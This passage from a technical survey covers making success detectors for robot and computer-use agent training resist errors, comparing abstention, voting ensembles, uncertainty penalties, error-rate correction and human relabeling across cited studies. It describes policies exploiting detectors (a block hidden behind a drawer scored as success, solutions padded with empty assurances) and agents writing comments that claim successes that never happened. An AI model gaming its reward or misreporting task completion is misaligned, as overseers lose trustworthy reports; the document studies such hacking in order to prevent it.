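The main objection to dropping unsure episodes is that the detector is probably least sure about difficult tasks and unfamiliar solutions, which the policy most needs to learn. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) proves that a classifier that decides a fixed share of cases has the lowest error when it decides the lowest-risk cases and abstains on the rest. If easy instructions are also easy to judge, following this rule fills the training data with easy instructions.

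The loss can be uneven. In the red-block figures, the detector is unsure about 11% of episodes, but these include 40% of the true successes, so an unsure episode is about five times as likely to be a success as a decided one.

Language-model results also support the objection, though none tests it directly. Xu and colleagues trained a model on questions with easily checked answers, and it scored 53.0% on a test with hard-to-check answers. Training on harder-to-check questions with the same rule-based checker gave 58.6%, and adding the second model gave 68.7%. The two sets of questions may have differed in other ways, but the gain from the second model came from better verdicts on the same kind of questions. Early in training, the rules found no correct answer in about 50% of groups, while stronger language models found none in 35%. The model therefore received no reward on some questions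 it had solved.

An engineer can check for this by recording coverage separately for each instruction. If nine instructions have 95% coverage and a tenth has 35%, overall coverage is still 89%. Labeling a random sample of the episodes on which the detector abstained, at several points in training, also helps. If a growing share of the policy's true successes falls among these episodes, the detector is probably failing to recognize new solutions.

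To separate the effect of having less data from the effect of losing particular episodes, the engineer can add a comparison run that drops as many episodes from each instruction as abstention does, but chooses them at random. The engineer should measure true success on every instruction, including those on which the detector usually abstains. If those instructions improve under random dropping but not under abstention, the episodes the detector abstained on were worth keeping and should go first to a more expensive checker.

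## Requiring several detectors to agree

An engineer can collect several verdicts on every episode, not just the doubtful ones, and reward an episode only if enough of its verdicts are positive. Such an ensemble can remove confident errors that would pass any threshold on a single score, but only if its members don't all make the same errors.

### Members and voting rules

An engineer can vary the members of an ensemble in five main ways:

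| What varies | What the members still share |
|---|---|
| Only chance, when one model answers the same question several times | The model, the question and the images |
| The wording of the question | The model and the images |
| The random seed used in training | The model's design and most or all of the training data |
| The base model | The images, and probably much of the public training data |
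| The sensor, such as a second camera or the robot's joint readings | The definition of success |

A majority rule rewards an episode if more than half of the detectors give a positive verdict, and a unanimity rule requires all of them to. *Increasing LLM response trustworthiness using voting ensembles* (2025) describes such rules as ranging from permissive to restrictive, depending on the share of detectors that must agree. Averaging the verdicts gives partial rewards, so three positive votes out of four give a reward of 0.75 unless the engineer adds a cutoff. Taking the lowest score is the same as unanimity for yes-or-no verdicts, and if the detectors produce scores, requiring the lowest one to pass a threshold means they must all pass it. An engineer can also subtract a penalty for disagreement from the reward, or give no verdict when the detectors disagree.

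### Independent votes

Suppose each of four detectors has a false-positive rate of 0.2 and a recall of 0.8, and their errors are independent. All four accept a given failure with probability 0.2⁴ = 0.0016, and a given success with probability 0.8⁴ = 0.41. The other rules fall in between:

| Positive votes needed | False-positive rate | Recall | J | Precision at a 5% base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
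| One detector alone | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.60 | 17% |
| 1 of 4 | 0.59 | 0.998 | 0.41 | 8% |
| 2 of 4 | 0.18 | 0.97 | 0.79 | 22% |
| 3 of 4 | 0.027 | 0.82 | 0.79 | 61% |
| 4 of 4 | 0.0016 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 93% |

Requiring all four detectors to agree raises precision from 17% to 93%, but it also loses half of the rewarded successes, so J falls below that of a single detector. Requiring three of the four to agree removes most false positives and slightly raises recall. If detectors were independent, unanimity would often be stricter than necessary.

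### Errors that members share

Now suppose that half of each detector's false positives come from failures that every detector accepts as successes, such as a block that has dropped out of the camera's view. These make up 10% of all failures. The detectors judge the other failures independently, and each accepts about 11% of them, which keeps its overall false-positive rate at 0.2. Requiring four detectors to agree now gives a false-positive rate of 0.1 instead of 0.0016, and requiring a hundred to agree would also give 0.1. The correlation between two detectors' errors on failures is 0.44 in this example.

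Language models judging text show correlations of about that size. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven developers on judging how one sentence relates to another. The test had 1,000 items, each labeled by 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. Under the formula used earlier for correlated episodes, the nine judges carry as much information as 2.18 independent ones, which the paper calls effective votes. Five judges give 1.96, and no number of judges with the same correlation could exceed 1/0.39, or about 2.6. When all nine gave the same answer, it was wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. Rewording the prompt or changing the randomness of the answers made almost no difference. Some of the "errors" may reflect ambiguous items, since people often disagreed about them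 too. But on items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges were still worth only 2.67 effective votes.

More accurate judges are not necessarily more independent. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), models chose the better of two answers. Three recent models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were each 91–93% accurate, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56, so together they were worth only 1.4 independent votes. They made the same error 7.7 times as often as expected by chance. In another panel, adding a copy of one judge trained with a different seed added the equivalent of only 0.11 independent votes.

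Combining strong and weak models helped more by this measure. When Hossain and colleagues added five smaller open models to a panel of six leading ones, the number of effective votes rose from 1.88 to 3.83. However, the mixed panel's majority verdict was 91.5% accurate, compared with 93.3% for the three-model panel. Weak models can make more independent errors simply because they make more errors.

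Effective votes measure how much information the average vote carries, so they don't directly give the false-positive rate when every member must agree. An engineer can measure that rate by labeling a sample of the policy's episodes and counting the failures that every member accepts.

### Four queries in ZeroGUI

*ZeroGUI* (Yang, Su and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest test with an agent. The researchers trained agents to operate a computer or phone through its screen. A 32-billion-parameter vision-language model read the instruction and every screenshot from an episode, then judged whether the task was complete. The researchers queried the model four times with randomness turned on and rewarded the agent only if all four answers were positive.

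To compare versions of the detector, they labeled a random set of episodes by hand. They also trained a separate agent with each version and tested the agents on tasks in a web browser, an email program and a video player. The table adds to their published percentages the smallest counts that match them. These counts imply 47 true successes in the labeled set.

| Detector | Precision | Recall | Accepted successes | False positives | Agent's success after training |
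|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One query, with the agent's own claims | 44.3% | 74.5% | 35 | 44 | 24.0% |
| One query, screenshots only | 53.7% | 61.7% | 29 | 25 | 25.6% |
| Four unanimous queries, screenshots only | 61.5% | 51.1% | 24 | 15 | 27.2% |

The effect of voting can also be worked out without knowing the size of the set, because

false positives = accepted successes × (1 − precision)/precision.

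For every 100 true successes, a single query accepted 61.7 and produced 53.2 false positives (61.7 × 0.463/0.537). Requiring four queries to agree reduced these to 51.1 accepted successes and 32.0 false positives (51.1 × 0.385/0.615). The agreement requirement therefore removed about 40% of the false positives and 17% of the accepted successes.

Independent queries would have reduced both recall and false positives much more. Recall would have fallen to 0.617⁴, or 14%, a loss of about three quarters of the accepted successes. The percentages don't include the false-positive rate, but if it was 0.3 for a single query, three more independent queries would have removed 97% of the false positives. Independent queries would have removed only 40% if a single query accepted 84% of all failures. More likely, the model usually repeated its verdict because it saw the same screenshots and the same question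 each time. Repetition removes errors caused by chance, but not errors caused by a detail that the model misses every time. The correlation between queries also limited the loss of recall, because most accepted successes passed all four queries.

If voting had the same effect on the lenient red-block detector, it would leave about 33 rewarded successes and 57 false positives per 1,000 episodes. Under the earlier assumptions about repeatable errors, false positives would grow to 32% of episodes during training, compared with 43% for the single lenient detector and 4% for the strict threshold.

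Voting raised the trained agent's success rate by 1.6 percentage points. This is weak evidence by itself, because success rates on the full benchmark varied by about one point between repeated tests. Still, the gain is consistent with the argument for favoring precision over J, because voting lowered J in this labeled set unless at least a third of the attempts had succeeded, and the untrained agent completed only 17.7% of the full benchmark's tasks.

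Hiding the agent's comments from the detector was as useful as voting and required no extra queries. The agent writes these comments as it works, and they sometimes report a success that never happened. Removing them cut false positives by 43% and accepted true successes by 17%, nearly the same reductions as voting produced. It also raised the trained agent's success rate by 1.6 points. Voting could not have fixed this problem well, because the detector would have read the same misleading comments in every query.

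Voting probably did not remove every error. The benchmark includes 30 impossible tasks, which the agent should decline. Judging from the published success rates, the agent correctly declined about 90% of them before training and 70% afterward. Yang and colleagues suggest that false positives made the agent overconfident, or that the detector lacked the knowledge of the software needed to recognize an impossible task. If the detector lacked that knowledge, all four queries would be affected, because they went to the same model.

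### Different prompts, models and conditions

An ensemble can vary its prompts and models instead of repeating the same query four times. *CUARewardBench* (Youtu-Agent Team, 2025) required unanimity across different prompts and vision-language models. On 272 recorded computer-use episodes, the ensemble's positive verdicts had a precision of 89.8%, higher than that of single models or a majority vote. But about half of those episodes (139) were successes. If only 5% had been successes, and the ensemble's true and false positive rates had stayed the same, its precision would have been about 31%, close to that of the lenient red-block detector. The team did not train an agent with these rewards.

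The choice of detectors can matter as much as their number. In *Vibe Coding on Trial*, Ullah and Serwadda (2026) tested every unanimous jury they could form from six language models, using model-written database queries whose correctness they could check by running them. Small juries of strong models accepted fewer wrong queries while still passing many correct ones, but the results depended heavily on which models were in the jury. The study did not train a policy on the verdicts.

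An engineer can also divide the question into parts. The *BlueLM-GUI Technical Report* (Ye, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent trained to operate real phones. The original judge looked at the whole episode once and passed it if it met any one of several conditions. The new judge checked separate conditions against chosen screenshots and required all of them to hold. It also judged every episode five times. The agent's success rate rose from 72.52% to 77.42%, a gain of about seven tasks on the 150-task benchmark.

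The five passes and the separately checked conditions were introduced together, so the comparison can't show how much each contributed. Ye and colleagues attribute the whole gain to measuring the same objective more accurately. However, going from "any condition" to "all conditions" also made the reward much stricter, which could have helped even with a single pass. Several model judges score the benchmark, and people review only the episodes on which the judges disagree. If those judges shared an error with the judge used in training, the final score could partly reflect exploitation of that error.

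*OS-Themis* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) divides the judging among several model calls. One call selects the milestones that a task requires, another checks each milestone against screenshots from before and after the relevant action, a third looks for missing or weak evidence, and a final call gives the verdict. On 1,409 episodes, this raised precision by 5.1 points and recall by 13.0, averaged across models, compared with a single judge that saw the last two screenshots. One of the models had accepted only 2.9% of successes as a single judge, which probably inflates the average gain in recall. Still, better evidence can improve both precision and recall, while requiring more votes from the same judge can only lower recall. Li and colleagues also report gains of up to 7.1% over their baselines from training phone agents with the system.

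### Training against the whole ensemble

Requiring every detector to agree blocks the reward for a behavior that any of them rejects, but during training the policy can still exploit a behavior that all of them wrongly accept. The errors that remain in the policy's episodes will increasingly be ones that all the detectors make, a shift that tests on recorded episodes can't show.

In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues studied reward models, which score answers by how well people are likely to rate them. Using an earlier generation of language models, they trained five base models from scratch with different random seeds, then fine-tuned each one five times. The resulting reward models were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data, but they disagreed much more about the outputs of a policy trained with one of them.

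Ensembles of five reward models did help. In one test, the researchers used reward models to pick the best of many candidate summaries, and a larger model compared each pick with the starting policy's output. A single reward model's picks won 85.3% of these comparisons. Picks by an ensemble whose members differed only in their fine-tuning seeds won 87.3%, and picks by one whose members had different base-model seeds won 90%. Averaging the members' scores worked about as well as taking the median, while using the lowest score was generally worse.

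But when they trained policies with these ensembles, some errors grew anyway. About half of a chat assistant's answers were lists, compared with roughly 8% of the answers in the human preference data. Summaries doubled in length, and a model trained for factual accuracy began leaving out numbers. All five ensemble members rewarded these habits, so combining their scores did not help. Eisenstein and colleagues think ensemble members disagree usefully near the cases they were trained to separate, but can all extrapolate in the same wrong direction on very different outputs.

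Using newer models from different developers did not solve the problem in Rentschler and Roberts (2026), *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*. They trained a language model on school math and based its reward on the probability that an evaluator would answer "Yes" when asked whether the solution was correct. When the model evaluated itself, accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%. In much longer training, the reward kept rising but accuracy collapsed, and the solutions filled with empty assurances that the answer had to be correct.

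Rentschler and Roberts then used four evaluators, the model itself and three fixed models from other developers. The reward became smoother, but accuracy collapsed late in training again. They averaged the logarithms of the four probabilities, so one very low probability reduced the result more than it would in an ordinary average. If three evaluators gave "Yes" a probability of 0.9 and the fourth gave it 0.01, the combined value would be 0.29, while an ordinary average would be 0.68. The collapse therefore suggests that the policy found wording that most or all of the evaluators rated highly. Requiring every evaluator to exceed a high threshold might have delayed the collapse, but they did not test that rule. When the model was its own only evaluator, giving that evaluator the true answer to 1% of the problems largely prevented the collapse.

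### A different sensor

If every detector receives the same misleading image, adding another detector may help less than adding another source of evidence. For example, a camera behind the drawer would show the missing red block even if every detector misread the front view.

Bedi (2026), in *How Visible Are Silent Manipulation Failures?*, measured how well a second check could catch false successes in two simulated tasks with a two-armed robot. A simple check of the robot's joint readings had already marked each episode as a success. Bedi trained one detector on joint speeds and another on a camera image of the final state. The true labels came from the simulator's hidden record.

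When the robot handed over a cube, the joint detector caught 97% of the false successes and the camera detector caught 99%. When it inserted a peg, they caught 65% and 94%. The peg test had 102 true and 48 false successes, so 68% of the first check's positive verdicts were correct. Requiring the joint detector to agree would raise precision to 83% but reject 19 of the true successes. Requiring the camera detector to agree would raise precision to 97% and reject one.

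The camera's advantage over joint readings could be larger on a real robot, because the joint detector relied on speed differences of about one part in a thousand, which sensor noise would probably hide. But the camera detector also had an easy task, since it located the object by its color in clean simulated images. Bedi ran the experiment with one random seed and did not train a policy on the results. Adding force measurements to the joint detector made no measurable difference, so a new type of sensor doesn't always help.

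The useful comparison is how many of the current detector's false positives a new check removes and how many accepted successes it loses:

| Change | False positives removed | Accepted successes lost |
|---|---|---|
| Three more independent votes (calculated) | 99% | 49% |
| Three more queries to the same model (Yang and colleagues) | 40% | 17% |
| Hiding the agent's claims (Yang and colleagues) | 43% | 17% |
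| Second detector using joint readings, peg task (Bedi) | 65% | 19% |
| Camera detector, peg task (Bedi) | 94% | 1% |

The tasks and starting detectors differ, so the rows can't be used to rank the methods in general. An engineer can get the same two figures for any detector proposed for the ensemble by labeling a sample of episodes that the current detector accepts.

### The cost in computation

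Yang and colleagues queried their detector four times for each episode, and each run covered up to 15 steps of screenshots. With 64 episodes per instruction, that meant 256 runs per instruction, so one pass through their 725 generated computer tasks would take about 186,000 runs. Ye and colleagues judged each of the 64 episodes in a training step five times, making 320 judgments per step. Ensembles of different models also need more memory, and the most varied ensemble that Eisenstein and colleagues built required training five base models from scratch.

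Under a unanimity rule, a detector can run its queries one at a time and stop at the first rejection, because one rejection decides the result. The lenient red-block detector would then need 1,000 first queries and at most three more for each of the 135 episodes the first query accepts. The total is at most 1,405 queries instead of 4,000, and the rule and error rates stay the same. The saving shrinks as the policy improves. At a base rate of 50%, the first query would accept 450 episodes, and the maximum would rise to 2,350. If the members need different amounts of compute, running the one that needs the least first usually saves more.

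The engineer could also spend the extra computation on one better detector. In Kohli's main test, the best single model scored 71.8% and the majority vote of all nine scored 72.0%. On two other sets of items, the best model beat the majority by 6.5 and 2.5 points. Labeled examples are needed both to find the best model and to check whether an ensemble's members make different mistakes.

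## Lowering the reward when the detector is uncertain

A yes-or-no vote ignores how far apart the detectors' scores are. An uncertainty penalty uses that information to lower the reward:

reward = mean score − weight × spread of the scores.

The spread is usually measured as the standard deviation, and the engineer chooses the weight. Suppose three detectors score two red-block episodes. The first ends with the block lying in the drawer, as in many training images. The second ends in a state unlike any in the training data.

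| | Familiar state | Unfamiliar state |
|---|---|---|
| Scores | 0.9, 0.9, 0.8 | 1.0, 0.9, 0.2 |
| Mean | 0.87 | 0.70 |
| Standard deviation | 0.05 | 0.36 |
| Reward at weight 0.5 | 0.84 | 0.52 |
| Reward at weight 2 | 0.77 | −0.01 |

At weight 2, the unfamiliar state earns slightly less than a clear failure that all three detectors score at 0, because the detectors agree on the failure and it therefore incurs no penalty. The penalty also doesn't correct errors that the detectors share. If all three wrongly scored a block behind the drawer at 0.95, the reward would stay at 0.95 at any weight.

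Some researchers subtract the variance, the square of the standard deviation. At weight 2, the rewards would then be 0.86 and 0.45, so a weight that works in one formula may be far too weak or too strong in the other. *Policy Optimized Text-to-Image Pipeline Design* (2025) describes a cutoff instead of a gradual penalty. The reward is the mean score if the spread is small enough and zero otherwise, which amounts to abstaining when the detector is unsure and counting each abstention as zero reward.

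### Where the uncertainty estimate comes from

The spread in the example comes from an ensemble, whose members have to differ enough to disagree about unfamiliar states. This is difficult if they all start from the same model. In *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles*, Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built five members by adding small trainable modules to one language model. The members' disagreement rose quickly early in training, which made it hard to tell good outputs from those of an overtrained policy. When the researchers also trained the modules to differ from one another, disagreement rose more gradually and distinguished the two better.

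Approximate Bayesian methods estimate how much a detector's score would vary across the models that fit its training data. One version that takes little compute, dropout, runs a single detector several times, each time with a random part of its network switched off, and measures how much the score changes. A third approach measures how far an episode's images are from the training images, usually after the detector has converted them into lists of numbers. This distance can mislead, because a new tablecloth may make an ordinary success look unfamiliar, and a failure in which the block is hidden behind the drawer may produce an image very close to those of real successes.

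All three approaches try to detect a lack of data, which more labels can fix. Ambiguity in the task can remain however many labels the engineer collects. If the instruction is "put the block near the drawer" and the block ends up 20 centimeters away, people may disagree about whether the robot succeeded. The members of a well-trained ensemble might then all score the episode at 0.5, and with no spread between the scores, the formula would subtract nothing. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) uses disagreement within an ensemble to measure lack of data and disagreement among annotators to measure ambiguity, and lowers the reward for both. However, rewriting an ambiguous instruction would probably help more than lowering the reward.

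### Early tests on language models

The penalty became popular in language-model training as a way to combine the scores of several reward models. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained ensembles of five small reward models on the judgments of a much larger one, which stood in for the true reward. In some experiments they reversed a quarter of the labels to imitate disagreement between people.

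They first used the ensembles to pick the best of up to 12,500 answers. With noisy labels, picking by the average score eventually lowered the true reward, but subtracting the variance prevented this. The ensembles improved on single reward models by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. Those gains apply to plain averaging too, so they can't all be due to the penalty.

In reinforcement learning, the uncertainty penalty reduced exploitation but did not end it. Adding a small penalty for moving away from the starting policy, with a weight of 0.01, ended it without notably reducing performance. With a single reward model, this second penalty had to be 20 times as large and made the final policy considerably worse. With noisy labels, the variance among the ensemble's scores grew about 2.5-fold when the policy trained on the average score, but only by about 20% when it trained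 on the penalized score.

Zhai and colleagues subtracted the standard deviation from the reward, measuring it relative to the average uncertainty of earlier outputs. On a summarization task with four random seeds, the "true" reward fell late in training only without the penalty. A larger reward model supplied this "true" reward, as in the experiments by Coste and colleagues, so neither result directly measures human preferences.

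### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Singha tested the combined discount in grid worlds and on two simulated walking robots. It reduced exploitation by up to 93.6% compared with other training methods and performed competitively when the reward was accurate. Safety violations stayed near zero when noise in the annotations rose from 10% to 30%. But the annotators were simulated, and the ensemble estimated the agent's future reward, so the result may not hold for a vision-language model judging whether instructions were followed. The method also assumes that the reward is most wrong where uncertainty is highest, which is false when all the detectors confidently make the same error.

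Language-model results show the penalty's drawbacks more clearly. *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (2025) compares several penalty weights for a reward model that estimates its own uncertainty. A weight of 0 worked about as well as an ordinary reward model, and 10 gave the best results. At 50, the policy stopped exploring and did not learn a stable strategy. Coste and colleagues found that most reasonable weights worked well, but their weights are on a different scale.

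Fu and Xue (2026) used the variance penalty as a baseline for their own reward model in *UMM-RM*. They trained one policy with each kind of reward and had a language model compare the answers. The best version of their method beat the policy trained with plain averaging by 4.4 percentage points (22.0% wins, 17.6% losses, the rest ties), the one trained with the penalty by 10.2 points, and the one trained with the ensemble's lowest score by 16.8 points. This suggests that the penalty did no better than averaging, although Fu and Xue did not compare the two directly. The ensemble of four also took about four times as long to train and run as a single reward model.

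### Penalizing new ways of succeeding

The main objection to the penalty is that it discourages new ways of succeeding along with new ways of fooling the detector, because both look equally unfamiliar. Zhai and colleagues found that their penalty improved the true reward but lowered the reward model's score. They think the score may have fallen because the penalty discouraged unfamiliar outputs, whether good or bad.

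Suppose both episodes in the earlier example are real successes, and they belong to a group of eight in which all the detectors score the other six at 0. The table shows each episode's advantage in group-relative training:

| Penalty weight | Familiar success | Unfamiliar success | Each failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +1.96 | +1.48 | −0.57 |
| 0.5 | +2.20 | +1.15 | −0.56 |
| 2 | +2.65 | −0.42 | −0.37 |

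With a penalty weight of 0.5, training reinforces the new behavior 22% less than it would without a penalty, so the policy would initially learn it more slowly. With a weight of 2, training discourages the new success slightly more than the failures.

The effect is worse when the new success is the only one in its group. The size of a lone reward cancels out, so only its sign affects the advantage, which is +2.65 at weight 0.5 and −2.65 at weight 2. The sign changes at a weight of about 1.97, where the penalized reward crosses zero. Setting negative rewards to zero would prevent the reversal, but the new success would then earn the same as a failure, and the group would leave the policy unchanged.

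*Sail into the Headwind* (Rashidinejad and Tian, 2024) is a theoretical analysis of language models that learn from a fixed set of human preferences. When a choice has few examples, chance can make a bad one look good or a good one look bad. Under the paper's model of human preferences, people prefer the worse of two answers 27% of the time when the true rewards differ by one point, so a single comparison can easily be wrong. Lowering the reward for rarely seen choices protects against bad choices that look good, but not against good choices that look bad. A starting policy that already makes good choices can therefore get worse if those choices are rare in the data. To address this, the paper adds a second mechanism that weakens the effect of untrustworthy labels in either direction.

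### Rewarding uncertain states

Researchers more concerned about exploration reward uncertainty instead. *MURAL* (Li, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) trains a classifier to tell examples of successful final states from the states the policy visits. An ordinary classifier can become certain that everything the policy does is a failure. The reward is then close to zero everywhere and gives the agent no basis for choosing one action over another.

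To score a state, MURAL in effect trains the classifier twice, once with the state labeled a success and once with it labeled a failure. The reward is

success probability from the first version / (success probability from the first + failure probability from the second).

MURAL sets the reward for a state by comparing two classifiers, one trained with that state labeled a success and the other with it labeled a failure. If the state resembles many known failures, the first classifier can't easily fit the success label, so the reward is low. If the state resembles nothing in the data, both classifiers can easily fit their labels, and the reward is about 0.5. Training two classifiers for every state would take far too long, so MURAL first trains one that can adapt to a new label in a single step.

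Li and colleagues prove a simple formula for the case in which the classifier learns about each state separately. A state that isn't among the success examples and that the policy has visited N times earns

1 / (N + 2).

A state's reward is 1/2 before the first visit, 1/10 after eight visits and 1/100 after 98. It falls because each visit adds the state to the training data as a failure. Real classifiers generalize between states, so an unfamiliar state that resembles the success examples can earn more than one that doesn't.

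Agents trained with MURAL learned two mazes and five simulated robot tasks, including picking up a ball and turning an object in a robotic hand. They generally learned faster than agents trained with an ordinary success classifier, and they outperformed agents that only sought new states. In a maze, an agent trained with the ordinary classifier got stuck near the goal but on the wrong side of a wall. The classifiers received exact positions from the simulator, which are easier to judge than camera images.

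The method encourages the agent to try an unfamiliar success but doesn't necessarily classify it as a success. If it looks unlike all the examples, its reward fades with repeated visits, as the reward for a failure does. Someone would have to add it to the examples for the agent to keep learning from it.

Rewarding uncertainty is reasonable when successes are rare, mistakes do little harm and the detector keeps learning from the states the policy visits. In a simulator, an agent can visit an unfamiliar state a few times, and the bonus soon disappears if the state turns out not to be a success. With a fixed detector, the uncertainty would never fall, so the policy could collect the bonus indefinitely. A penalty makes more sense in that case, especially in long training runs or on a physical robot that could break something.

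How training fails can also help the engineer choose. In robot experiments, *SOLE-R1* distinguishes runs where the detector reported high success but true success was low from runs where both were low. General-purpose models such as GPT-5, used as detectors, mostly produced the first kind. The specialized SOLE-R1 detector more often produced the second, because its rewards were sometimes too flat or noisy to learn from. A penalty could help in the first case if the detectors disagree about the false positives. In the second, it would probably worsen the shortage of reward. An engineer can also use both methods by penalizing uncertain success scores and adding an exploration bonus that doesn't depend on the detector.

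### Correcting for known error rates

Instead of estimating uncertainty for each episode, the engineer can measure the detector's average error rates and correct the reward for them. The earlier formula for the average reward under random errors also applies to successes and failures separately. With r as 1 for a true success and 0 for a failure, it becomes

average verdict = false-positive rate + J × r.

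Solving for r gives

corrected reward = (verdict − false-positive rate) / J.

For the lenient red-block detector, these are the rewards of 1.29 and −0.14 given earlier. True successes then earn an average of 0.8 × 1.29 − 0.2 × 0.14, or about 1, and failures earn an average of about 0. These averages are correct, although each individual reward is too high or too low.

Sumyk and Kosovan tested this correction on a computer-use agent called UI-TARS. They wrote 7,560 tasks for macOS, Windows and Linux and kept a third of them for measuring the detector's error rates on each system. They trained the agent on the rest, along with tasks from three other collections, then tested it on a separate benchmark for each system:

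| Training | macOSWorld | Windows Agent Arena | OSWorld (Linux) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.084 | 0.331 | 0.283 |
| One model for all systems, raw reward | 0.129 | 0.383 | 0.385 |
| One model for all systems, corrected reward | 0.144 | 0.403 | 0.399 |
| One model per system, raw reward | 0.149 | 0.357 | 0.418 |
| One model per system, corrected reward | 0.203 | 0.442 | 0.432 |

The correction helped in all six comparisons. With a separate model for each system, the average gain was the 5.1 percentage points mentioned earlier, but the gain on OSWorld was only 1.4 points. With one model for all systems, the average gain was 1.6 points. Sumyk and Kosovan give no error bars, so chance could explain some of these differences. They also write in their conclusion that the raw reward slightly hurt performance on OSWorld, but in their results it raised success from 28.3% to 41.8%.

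Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, tested the same correction on language models solving math problems. They added random errors at the same rates as in the red-block example, and the corrected runs performed almost as well as runs with perfect verdicts. They also tested a second correction, which needs only the share of successes that the detector misses. It multiplies each answer's update by that share if the detector accepts the answer, and by that share minus 1 if it doesn't. If the detector misses 20% of successes, the two multipliers are 0.2 and −0.8.

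In a more realistic test, a small language model rechecked some answers that a rule-based checker had rejected, to estimate how often the checker was wrong. Using that estimate in the second correction raised average scores by 1.4 to 2.4 points across four models, compared with using the rules alone.

### What a fixed correction leaves unchanged

Applying the same correction to every episode only shifts and rescales the reward. For the red-block detector, the correction multiplies every verdict by 1.43 and subtracts 0.14. Suppose again that all the false positives are blocks behind the drawer, which the detector always accepts. Each of these failures now earns 1.29, while a true success earns 1 on average because the detector sometimes misses it. Failures average zero only because the other failures each earn −0.14. The agent still has at least as much incentive to put the block behind the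 drawer as to succeed.

The shift has no effect on the policy in expectation, because adding the same amount to every reward doesn't favor any episode over another, and the policy can't make all episodes more likely at once. Rescaling changes the size of each update but not its direction. Sumyk and Kosovan acknowledge this, but note that the size of the rewards can affect training stability in practice. Ordinary group-relative training cancels the whole correction, so it removes that effect too.

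The gains must therefore have another cause. Sumyk and Kosovan used PPO, in which a second model, called the critic, predicts the reward. Until its predictions are accurate, a reward of −0.14 for a failure can push the policy away from the actions it took, while a reward of 0 may have little effect. Larger rewards may also have acted like a higher learning rate. Another possible cause is that the final reward shrinks with every step of the episode. If it shrank by 1% per step, for example, a penalty of 0.14 would fall to about 0.13 after 10 steps and 0.09 after 50. If episodes vary in length, failing late would then bring a smaller penalty than failing early, which might encourage an agent to keep working on a long task.

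Error correction also doesn't explain the pattern of gains well. The correction helped most with one model per system, even though it was only a single shift and rescaling there. The gain was smaller with one model for all systems, where error rates differed between systems and the correction could at least change how much each system counted in training.

Cai and colleagues avoided the cancellation by changing the training method. For the first correction, they subtracted the average reward of the other answers in the group and divided by a fixed or slowly changing number. The subtraction still cancels the shift, leaving the raw verdict on a different scale. Much of the gain over ordinary group-relative training could therefore come from no longer dividing by each group's standard deviation. The second correction amounts to subtracting a fixed 0.8 from every verdict. When the detector rejects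 a whole group, ordinary group-relative training provides no learning signal, but this version discourages every answer in the group.

Cai and colleagues also tested errors that depended on an answer's format. Training on the uncorrected rewards lowered the average score from 20.3% to 17.6%, while the two corrections raised it to 31.2% and 31.9%. However, only the rate of missed successes varied with format. The false-positive rate was always 20%, so the model couldn't get more false positives by changing format, and the test can't show whether the corrections prevent exploitation. Their analysis shows that a bias remains when errors depend on features of the answer other than its correctness, and they recommend improving the detector in such cases.

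To help identify the cause of the gains, the engineer could train a control policy with the same method but with error rates from an unrelated detector. If that policy improved just as much, the gains would not be due to the measured error rates.

Sumyk and Kosovan suggest measuring error rates separately for each type of task. This could balance the rewards between easy and hard instructions, but within one instruction it would still only shift and rescale them. To make the block behind the drawer unattractive to the agent, the correction would have to apply only to those episodes, which requires a way to recognize them.

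## Having people relabel the states the policy reaches

A person watching the red-block robot can usually see that the block is behind the drawer. If the engineer retrains the detector on that person's label, the detector can learn to stop rewarding this failure, which a fixed correction can't do. But a training run produces thousands of episodes, so the engineer has to decide which ones to show a person and how often.

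### The loop

Singh, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering*, developed this method for robots. Their detector is a classifier that scores single camera images. The method, which they call reinforcement learning with active queries (RAQ), works as follows:

1. Train the classifier on an initial set of labeled images.
2. Train the policy for a fixed number of steps. The reward is the logarithm of the classifier's success probability, so it is near 0 for a confident "success" and −4.6 for a probability of 1%.
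3. Of all the states the policy has reached since the last query, pick the one with the highest score.
4. Ask a person whether that state is a success.
5. Add the image and the answer to the labeled set, and retrain the classifier.
6. Recompute the rewards of stored experience, then return to step 2.

Step 6 is necessary when the training method reuses old experience. If an image of a false positive kept its old reward, the policy would keep learning from the mistake even after the classifier had been corrected. Singh and colleagues therefore stored no rewards and computed them with the current classifier each time the algorithm reused an old experience. Ordinary group-relative training discards each batch after using it, so it has few old rewards to recompute. The policy still keeps what it learned from earlier false positives until new rewards counteract it.

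### Which states to label

Singh and colleagues found that labeling the highest-scoring states worked best, though they give no numbers for the comparison. The common rule of labeling the states where the classifier is least sure, with scores near 0.5, did not work very well. They argue that the classifier needs to stop rewarding failures, which doesn't require it to be accurate everywhere, because a failure can only get a high reward if it has a high score. The policy is also trained to reach high-scoring states, so if a failure is scored too high, the policy will learn to reach it more often.

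The earlier threshold table for the red-block task illustrates this. Suppose the detector rewards scores above 0.9. Of 1,000 episodes, 65 score between 0.5 and 0.7. Labeling those would find 57 failures, none of which the detector rewards. Labeling only the nine episodes that score above 0.98 would find four of the five failures that the detector rewards.

A real success with a score of 0.1 never reaches the top of the rule's list, so the person never sees it. The highest-scoring states may also be near copies of one another, which is a reason to take only one from each group of attempts. Because the rule selects unusual episodes, measuring error rates still requires a random sample.

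### VICE-RAQ on a physical robot

With RAQ, a person labels only a tiny share of the states the robot visits. To use the rest, Singh and colleagues combined it with an older method called VICE, which treats every visited state as a failure. The combination, VICE-RAQ, starts with images of success only. If the person labels a state a failure, nothing changes, because it is already a negative example. If the person labels it a success, its image joins the success examples. The automatic negatives are therefore the main protection against false positives, while the person mainly supplies new examples of success.

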